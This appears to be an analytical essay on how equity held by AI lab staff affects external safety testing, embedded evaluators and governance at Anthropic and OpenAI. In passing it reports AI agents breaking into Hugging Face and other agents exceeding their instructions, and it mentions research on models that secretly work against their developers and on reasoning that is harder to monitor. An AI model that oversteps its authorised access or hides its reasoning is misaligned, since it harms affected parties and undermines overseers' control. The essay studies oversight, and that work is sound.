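The conflict is greater if the money goes to people who scrutinise AI labs. Staff money has already reached political groups that support AI safety rules, including Public First and Dream NYC. The Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns, but as of October, Anthropic had disclosed little about which organisations the fund would support. They could include outside evaluators.

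If an evaluator kept $20 million of donated Anthropic shares as a reserve, a critical report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost it $1 million. The evaluator could avoid this loss by selling the shares at once, but next year's gift would still depend on the share price and on whether the donors liked its work. Some of the donors might have built the models it was testing.

Evaluators can still have good reason to accept donations from lab employees. An evaluator that depends on a lab's contracts can lose all its income by annoying one manager, while gifts from a few hundred employees are harder to cut off. The donors may also be the employees who most want their lab to test properly. But if a group examines both Anthropic and its rivals, money from Anthropic's staff would make any harsh report on OpenAI look suspect, even if the report was correct.

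The OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can stop a release, is already in a similar position. It came out of OpenAI's restructuring with about $130 billion of the company's stock. A decision that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would have cost the Foundation $6.5 billion that it could otherwise have given away, so its directors might hesitate to stop a release even if they wanted nothing for themselves.

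### Whether people speak more freely after selling

Published accounts of these sales give totals, caps and numbers of sellers but not the sellers' names, so outsiders can't check whether the people who cashed out became more outspoken.

A rough comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't suggest that cashing out makes staff more willing to speak. By July 2026, OpenAI's current and former staff had sold up to $8.2 billion of stock in the two sales since late 2024, while Anthropic's employees had recently passed up a chance to sell. Yet Anthropic's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" at a higher rate than OpenAI's. The companies also differ in other ways, such as whom they hire, and those differences could have hidden some effect of cash.

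Kokotajlo, Markov and Coxon all spoke out with their equity at risk or already given up. But they are unusually determined, and the first prediction is about employees who would speak out only if they risked less money by doing so.

Departures also don't settle whether cashing out frees staff to speak. CTech mentions a wave of senior people leaving OpenAI around the time of the August 2026 sale. Money makes it easier to leave, but a rich former employee may prefer a quiet life to a public argument with her old colleagues. If someone who might have objected from inside leaves and says nothing, cashing out has slightly weakened scrutiny.

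The anonymous employees in Mills's report came forward within days of the first chance to sell Anthropic shares on the market. This timing is weak support for the first prediction, because some of them worked at OpenAI, which hasn't listed, and people who felt free to speak would have had less reason to hide their names. The experiment by Scheetz and colleagues doesn't support the prediction either, since participants who planned to sell their stock were no more likely to report a fraud than those who planned to keep it.

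OpenAI could use its own records to learn more about whether cashing out frees staff to speak. In the December 2024 sale, only people who had received their grants at least two years earlier could sell, up to $10 million each. People who received grants just before and just after the cutoff had probably joined for much the same reasons and done much the same work. If those who could sell went on to sign more letters, raise more concerns internally or criticise the company more often after leaving, the cash would be the most likely reason. However, only about 400 people were eligible, so there may be too few near the cutoff to detect anything but a very large effect.

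## Whether staff pressure has led labs to commission external testing

Even when employees feel free to speak, staff pressure can lead to external testing only if employees want it, managers know this, and managers worry about losing those employees. The lab must then commission a test and act on the result. The best case to examine is from autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Some staff clearly wanted this and their managers knew. But there is very little evidence that either company agreed because it feared losing staff, and both had other reasons.

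### The agreements of autumn 2026

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and committed Anthropic to doing so (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Altman called such access "a great idea" on 12 September, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

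On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that investigates how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their inner workings. The published terms differ a lot:

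| Evaluator | Size and length | Access | Limits on the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | Roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
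| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. An engineer worried about a model could therefore raise it with METR informally. OpenAI is more restrictive. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI might therefore learn of the employee's concern before Apollo does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told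 NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have access comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the agreements as a retreat from the September pledge, though possibly a temporary one. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

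Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, a condition it can't apply to its own staff. Payment is a harder problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, only the use of computers and office space.

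### The reasons the labs gave

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm. Evaluators can look at this material and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of late September in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

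OpenAI says the assessors will give people a clearer view of how labs evaluate and manage risks. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the accord and doesn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

None of these reasons is about recruiting or keeping staff. That is only weak evidence against staff pressure, since a company that had given in to its employees would have little reason to say so publicly.

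### What else could explain the agreements

The agreements followed several events within a few months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and more than a thousand lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" about a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Journalists and outside investigators also found more cases in which AI agents had exceeded their instructions, one every week or two from late August by Сизов's count. Timing alone can't show which of these events, if any, led to the agreements.

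Of the possible causes of outside examination, the break-in has the strongest evidence. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR to audit the incident. Without the break-in there would have been nothing to audit, so the causal link doesn't have to be inferred from dates.

The incident was also an argument for putting evaluators inside the labs. Outside testers had usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to do the work itself, but the reasoning is sound, since a test just before release can't prevent harm that a model does during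 development.

Still, outside assessment was getting deeper before July, so the break-in probably sped up an existing trend. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR had also reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports by May.

Competition seems to have mattered too. Mowshowitz says Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's, and NPR says it came after both the break-in and Anthropic's announcement. If Altman was matching Anthropic, he may have been thinking about researchers who could choose between the two companies, which would be a form of staff pressure. He may equally have been thinking about customers or newspapers.

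California's lawsuit against OpenAI is easier to rule out as the reason for the testing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI announced its four assessors the same day, but Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November. The filing can't have prompted agreements that already existed, though OpenAI may have known that a suit was coming.

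Binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of September, so new laws were not an immediate threat. A lab might volunteer for testing partly to keep such laws from passing. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

### Whether staff wanted outside tests

Staff pressure has led some labs to commission external testing. The clearest evidence is *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired. Their first recommendation is that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside auditors, and they count the company's work with auditors that summer among their proudest achievements. About 120 current and former lab employees had earlier backed a California bill that would have required annual audits.

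Neither group's views show what a typical employee thinks. The three researchers worked with outside experts as part of their jobs, and the bill was about audits rather than model tests. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement had many more signatories, eventually 1,171, but it did not ask for external tests.

There is no documented case of lab staff campaigning against external testing, and none seem to have petitioned against giving METR access. Press accounts of the 2026 agreements describe complaints that the evaluators' access was too narrow. The 2023 staff letter at OpenAI was about the board rather than external testing.

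This doesn't prove that all staff welcome testers. An employee who dislikes them can resist without a petition, by answering their questions slowly or telling her manager there is no time for testing. Outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

### Whether managers listened, and what they feared

OpenAI managers knew that some of their safety staff wanted to work closely with outsiders. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable by humans, and the letter says he discussed this with executives and board members.

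At the end of September OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Koch reports a similar account from Balesni, who says he heard it was for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and she says she reported the mistake within minutes.

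OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Koch and his co-authors campaign for whistleblowers, and all three former employees have an obvious interest in having their own version believed.

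Whoever is right, fear of losing safety researchers did not stop OpenAI from dismissing these three. Dismissing three people from a staff of thousands is also far less serious for a company than losing nearly everyone, which the board risked in 2023. No lab's staff are publicly known to have made a similar threat to leave over external testing.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised. The researchers' letter may have helped save the agreement, or OpenAI may have intended to sign it all along.

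At Anthropic, there is better evidence that staff persuaded managers than that they frightened them. The letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular. Amodei signed that statement, and his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", describes embedded evaluators as the key step for checking whether companies keep any promise to slow down. So an idea that circulated among staff at several labs became part of the case for outside evaluators. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace himself and might have reached the same conclusion without the statement.

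A larger share of staff signed the July statement at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and Anthropic gave evaluators more access. This is what we would expect if pressure from worried staff were the main cause, but a comparison of only two companies is weak evidence. Anthropic's leaders also favored outside evaluation more than OpenAI's did, which could explain the difference.

### Whether labs act on the results

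Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version along the lines the review anticipated. This suggests that outside reviewers can at least change what a lab publishes.

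The next risk report, in August, covered the danger that AI will speed up AI research, and it led to a more serious disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

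The public and private versions of the August report also differed. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference became known only because an outsider had read both versions.

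The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. For this assessment, it could remove anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it described in October. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

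Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because the company can withdraw METR's access at any time. He also notes that some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares a building with some lab employees. These ties could make METR's reports gentler, but they could also give lab staff a way to tell evaluators what to look for.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets the assessor take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also give the committee its full findings, including those it can't publish. The committee can halt a release, so a bad result could have consequences even if it is never published. Transluce's six-week assessment began in early December, so it is too soon to know what the committee will do.

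### Complaints about testing time

Staff had complained about rushed tests long before outside testers worked inside the labs. In 2024, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. METR and Apollo examined GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released a version that produced text. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months.

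OpenAI later described broader outside testing. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), it said that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also lists outside assessments of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. In July 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* listed an assessment of GPT-5.6 that included pre-release versions.

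These accounts show more testers looking at more dangers, but they omit how many days any tester had. The complaint was about time, so there is no way to tell whether OpenAI fixed it. Apollo now has four months at OpenAI to study how the company trains and monitors its models, not to decide whether a particular model is ready for launch.

The 2024 complaint didn't stop the launch of GPT-4o, and the one in April 2025 came nineteen months before OpenAI's embedded agreements. The complaints may have added to the pressure for better testing over that period, but neither produced an obvious change at the time. Timing also matters to OpenAI, whose September 2026 principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

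### Staff pressure compared with other drivers

Calling staff pressure "unreliable" could mean that it pushes against testing, that it fades when the stakes rise, or that outsiders can't observe it. There is more evidence for some of these problems than for others, and they need different remedies.

Equity may give employees a reason to oppose testing, but there is no documented case of them doing so. There is more reason to think that staff pressure for testing fades. An employee's objection matters most just before a big launch, but that is also when it could cost her company the most and is most likely to anger her managers. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The dismissed employees aren't neutral, but some people at OpenAI have probably become more careful about speaking up.

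The best established of the three is that staff pressure is hard to observe, because most arguments about testing happen in meetings and private messages. If OpenAI's staff go quiet next year, they may be satisfied or scared, and a regulator relying on them to demand tests would not know which.

Incidents have clearly led to outside scrutiny, as the METR audit shows, but their worst fault as a source of pressure is that somebody has to get hurt first. They can also make a company more secretive. Koch says that OpenAI disclosed the July break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. The pressure may also fade quickly. Altman promised employee-like access in September, and by November OpenAI was offering much less.

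A law requiring tests would apply before every launch, however much money was at stake, and anyone could read it. But companies can lobby to block or weaken it. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill that would have required audits. The White House Accord is not a substitute, because President Trump called its commitments only "morally binding", and Koch argues that under such a system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. A lab that expects to be sued has a reason to show that it took care, but its lawyers may prefer not to have an outsider's written list of faults.

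There is no good evidence that customers or insurers drove the 2026 agreements. Anthropic may have had business customers in mind, since it says Accenture will bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI. A bank that builds services on a model would want to know that the model is safe to use. But it might also want the newest model quickly, and it would bear little of the harm if the model helped somebody attack a stranger. Its demands would mostly be in private contracts.

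Insurers have less reason to oppose testing, since they pay for accidents and gain nothing from an early launch. But they cap their payouts. With a $100 million cap, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger disaster. An insurer could also refuse to cover AI at all.

Employees have an advantage over all of these because they can know about a problem before it hurts anyone. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models was becoming harder to monitor, a problem that a customer or an insurer would have struggled to discover alone. Even if the law required testing, testers would still depend on people like him to tell them where to look.

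## Pay and governance rules that could reduce the conflict

In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed his future co-founder Elon Musk a plan for an AI lab that addressed this conflict. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the email, which became Exhibit 5 in the case. Altman proposed paying researchers a competitive salary plus equity in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their financial upside would be "uncorrelated to what they build, which should eliminate some of the conflict". He also thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the board that governed it.

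Musk answered, "Agree on all." In November he offered SpaceX stock as an alternative, but in another email that month he objected that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". In 2019 OpenAI gave its staff a claim on its own profits instead.

### Paying staff in other companies' shares

A lab could adopt a version of Altman's idea today by paying staff in shares of an index fund. Suppose the lab makes up 3% of the fund. A test result that cut the lab's value by 5% would lower the fund by only 0.15%. A disaster that cut the lab's value by 60% and every other company's by 5% would lower it by 6.65%. An employee paid this way gains from testing if more than about one finding in 44 would otherwise have led to disaster, compared with one in 12 for an employee paid in the lab's own shares.

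Replacing employees' company stock with fund shares would weaken their financial motive for resisting scrutiny together and for biased beliefs. It would do less to help individuals speak up, because an employee who is fired can lose unvested fund shares just as she can lose unvested stock.

Y Combinator equity might not have stayed uncorrelated for long, since start-ups of every kind now build on AI models. Cost is a bigger problem, because a lab can issue its own shares without spending cash but would have to buy the fund's. Replacing OpenAI's stock pay, which averages $1.5 million for roughly 4,000 people, would take about $6 billion a year. People who expected the lab to do well would also have a reason to join a rival that paid in its own stock. Google DeepMind comes closest to this arrangement, because its staff receive shares in Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

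### Shares that vest on safety results

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests keeping equity but tying it to safety. Many companies already grant performance share units, which turn into a variable number of shares after about three years. Some link executives' pay to targets such as lower carbon emissions. A lab could give its staff more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if accidents happened. The chapter names no AI lab that does this.

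The chapter's first objection is that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it has great influence over everyone's pay. A company's board normally makes these decisions, but a board that has drifted from its mission could quietly relax the targets. The chapter favors an outside body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic's stockholders can apparently override the trust, and many of them would be employees whose bonuses the trust was setting.

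The second objection is that some harms appear only after shares have vested. A biased model may come to light within months, but a danger that appears in twenty years won't deter a researcher whose shares vest in three. The chapter rejects much longer vesting because recruits would dislike it. The timing objection is weaker for failures like OpenAI's July 2026 break-in, which became public well within a normal vesting period.

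A third problem is that safety-linked vesting could make each employee more reluctant to speak up, even if it makes staff as a group favour safety. If everyone loses shares after an accident, an employee who reports a near miss is taking money from her colleagues.

Labs could avoid some of the conflict by rewarding employees when a test takes place, whatever its result. In the earlier example, an employee with $10 million of shares lost $17,000 on average from an outside test. If just 1% of her shares vested only if outsiders tested each new model before launch, she would lose $100,000 by skipping a test. She would still prefer lenient testers, so someone other than staff and management would have to choose them.

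### Debt that penalises a change of mission

The same chapter describes two unusual kinds of debt. A company doesn't have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets agreed social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" is low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either could raise cash to pay staff, so that fewer of them needed equity. Both would also make shareholders lose money if they pushed the company away from its social goals or mission.

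The penalty has to be large to matter. At OpenAI's August 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a $1 billion bond is about 0.1% of the company's value. If dropping a safety commitment raised the valuation by 1%, shareholders would gain more than $8 billion, far more than the $1 billion needed to repay the bond. Debt that converts into shares could hurt shareholders more. If it converted into a tenth of all the shares, a $10 million stake would shrink to about $9 million, ignoring the saving from no longer owing the debt.

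Staff would then have a reason to restrain their managers, so this mainly addresses collective resistance. The lenders would also have a reason to watch the company, because they get paid when it breaks its promise. But they might call an honest change of policy a betrayal, and a court would need a clear definition of the mission to settle the dispute. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

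According to the chapter, the main obstacle is finding buyers, since few large investors will lend on such poor terms and a private start-up can't sell to the general public. Anthropic's listing removes part of that obstacle, at least for Anthropic. But the listing isn't evidence that the public would buy such debt, and the chapter gives no example of a lab that has issued any.

### Cash pay or recusal for people who decide on releases

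A lab could pay the people who assess models and approve releases in cash instead of equity, and leave everyone else's pay unchanged. Alternatively, it could bar anyone with a large stake in the company from taking part in release decisions. Paying twenty people $1.5 million each would cost $30 million a year, which either OpenAI or Anthropic could afford.

Paying an employee in cash instead of shares removes a financial reason to hide a bad result, but also a financial reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy the company's value. She would have to be motivated more by her conscience and reputation. Cash pay would not remove every bias, since Moore and colleagues found in experiments that being on a side was enough to slant people's estimates. She would still have a manager and a salary to lose, and most of her friends at work would own shares.

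Recusal is cheaper but harder to apply. On one set of estimates, the median Anthropic employee held slightly more than $10 million of equity at the listing, so barring everyone with more than $1 million from a decision would probably exclude most of the people who understand the models. A lab could let them give evidence and leave the decision to others, but those others would need to be able to tell when the evidence was slanted.

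OpenAI's 2019 recusal rules covered directors with a financial interest but not employees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees who oversee the company are meant to have no financial interest in it.

### Sale dates, critics' equity and pledges

A private lab could write the dates of share sales into its equity contracts and give up the power to cancel a sale or exclude anyone from it. Employees who criticised the company would then know they could still sell, because the company could no longer quietly punish them by shutting them out of a sale.

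Fixed dates also give staff a reason to delay bad news. If a test result would take 5% off the share price, an employee about to sell 45% of a $10 million stake gains $225,000 by delaying the result until after the sale. Small, frequent sales are safer than one big one, because spreading the same sales over twelve months cuts the gain from a one-month delay to about $19,000.

The promise matters most after a serious accident, but it is also hardest to keep then, because everyone may want to sell and no investor may want to buy. The company could promise to buy the shares itself, but it might need the cash to survive. OpenAI has said only that it would try to hold a sale about once a year. Anthropic considered making employees fix their sales in advance, which would bind only the staff. Its stock market listing helps employees more, because management can't close the market once the lock-up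 ends.

A lab can address the threat Daniel Kokotajlo faced by guaranteeing that critics keep their vested equity. OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested units and to give former staff the same sales limit as current staff. A lab could strengthen such promises by writing them into each grant so that employees could enforce them in court. Even enforceable promises wouldn't have helped Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested.

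Protecting unvested shares is much harder. A lab could let shares keep vesting for a year after it dismissed someone who had recently raised a safety concern. But an employee who expected to be fired for bad work could then raise a concern to keep her shares vesting. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in September 2026, the two sides disagreed completely about why. An arbitrator would have to settle such disputes, and until the ruling, the employee would not know whether she would get the shares.

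Advance pledges, like those of Anthropic's founders, reduce what the donor personally stands to lose. The employee in the earlier example, with $100 million of shares, would lose $170,000 from a test but would pay only $20,000 to protect strangers. If she had pledged 80% of her shares and didn't care how much the charity received, her own loss would fall to $34,000, but she would still oppose the test. If she did care how much it received, the pledge would hardly help unless the charity sold the shares immediately.

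### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Overseers who own no shares are supposed to resist pressure from people who do. Anthropic's trustees choose four of its seven directors, and the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote, choose the other three. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees appoint one another by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Staff and investors have no vote on who becomes a trustee.

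The trust's majority of four on the seven-member board is less secure than it looks. One of its four seats was vacant in early October, leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, as a LessWrong user explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors could not outvote the rest if he disagreed. Zinner also mentions an extra approval requirement for one of the four seats.

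*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors or replace them, but they couldn't stop the release themselves. Most of the trustees are also not AI specialists. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Outside testers are therefore more important, because without them the trustees would have to rely on shareholding staff to tell them what a model can do.

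A supermajority of stockholders can also override the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes original terms under which the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The charter that loops examined contains no such override, so it is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust has since appointed directors, which partly answers that criticism, but nobody has yet seen it insist on anything expensive.

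The trustees face more legal danger from being strict than from being lax. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue them. Stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow a profitable risk.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers on paper. It can replace every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Fried and Reiter classify its directors as fully insulated, because OpenAI's investors have no equivalent of the Anthropic override.

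Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the foundation owns a large block of OpenAI stock. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises research on other foundation-owned companies, which suggests that keeping foundation directors separate from the business's managers helps stop the profit motive from taking over. OpenAI has done this for two directors. Stokel-Walker reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

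The committee's powers come from an agreement with California's attorney general, so OpenAI's managers can't drop them on their own, but they can ask to renegotiate. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI might do so if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. Employees waiting to sell their shares would have a reason to support that request.

### Whether these bodies could withstand another staff revolt

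The directors who fired Altman in 2023 had the legal power to do so, but they reversed the decision because they couldn't run the company without its staff. Better legal drafting doesn't solve that problem, because an attorney general can refuse to let OpenAI weaken its safety committee but can't make engineers keep working there.

The safety committee would have a better chance if it only delayed a model. Suppose an employee has $10 million of vested shares and $6 million unvested, and the delay lowers the share price by 5%. She loses $800,000 on paper, but resigning would cost her the unvested shares unless another employer replaced their value, so her threat to leave would not be very believable. In 2023, by contrast, staff feared that OpenAI would collapse, which would have made their equity worthless whether they stayed or left.

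Repeating Microsoft's offer would also be expensive for another company. Microsoft expected to spend about $25 billion on some 770 people. Anthropic's employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares at the listing. Those who left could keep their vested shares, but if even a quarter of the total was unvested, a rival would need $58 billion to replace the unvested shares.

Anthropic's staff might not need to threaten to leave, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees might also matter more in ordinary shareholder votes if the founders were divided. Lichtenberg explains that when most of the founders can't agree, their special share follows the split among Class A shares, which include employees' holdings. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. A revolt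 led by the founders would be the hardest for the trustees to resist, since it would combine the formal votes with the threat to leave.

Evidence might protect overseers better than another clause in the charter. In 2023, OpenAI's staff complained that the directors had given them no evidence. A committee that could show employees a serious finding from an outside tester would at least let them debate it. Some would still side with management, but they might be fewer than the 97% who did at OpenAI.

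### Mandatory external testing

A law could require every developer above a certain size to let outsiders test its models, whether or not its employees wanted this. Equity could still bias employees or keep them quiet, but that would not prevent the tests.

Pay and governance rules depend on a lab choosing to adopt them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that citizens who believe AI is a serious threat shouldn't rely on private arrangements to address it, because employees and investors who doubt the threat can go to less careful companies. Fried and Reiter likewise expect rivals to take any profitable opportunity that a company gives up for its mission, and they advise regulators not to count on most firms to install strong overseers voluntarily.

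A law requiring tests at every lab should also reduce what staff stand to lose from a bad result. When only one lab is tested, customers see its faults but not its rivals', so an ordinary fault should do less damage to a lab's share price if all of them are tested. Suppose the fall after a bad result shrinks from 5% to 2%. A shareholder would then favour testing if at least one finding in thirty would otherwise have led to a disaster. With a 5% fall, the threshold would be one in twelve.

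A legal requirement may turn into a formality, because models change faster than legislation and a lab could train its models to pass a fixed list of tests. The law could let the testers choose the tests, but this would give a few private organisations a lot of power over when a company may launch. It would then also need to set the testers a deadline and give the lab a right of appeal.

Labs might also pick friendly testers, and the auditing experiments suggest that even honest testers would favour whoever hired them. A regulator could instead assign the testers and collect the fees. It would still have to find enough qualified people, many of whom would have worked at the labs and might still own shares in them. Any testing law should therefore have its own rule about testers' equity.

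A $2 million outside test would be trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up with $10 million in the bank. A size threshold would exempt small developers, but it could miss one with a dangerous model. Outside access also gives more people a chance to leak or steal a model, so testers would need security as good as the lab's. This is a strong argument for having them work on the lab's premises.

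Foreign competition is harder to address. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, asked in the ABC News report whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their safeguards as they faced more competition, including from Chinese models that answer almost anything. A national testing law would not remove that pressure, and might increase it if testing took months. This is a good reason to keep tests quick and seek international agreement, but it does little to justify skipping tests, since a dangerous American model can do harm whatever Chinese companies release.

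A law that covered only public launches would also miss models that labs use internally, including those behind OpenAI's July break-in. To cover these models, the law would have to apply during development, when there is no launch date to prompt a test and outsiders may not know the model exists.
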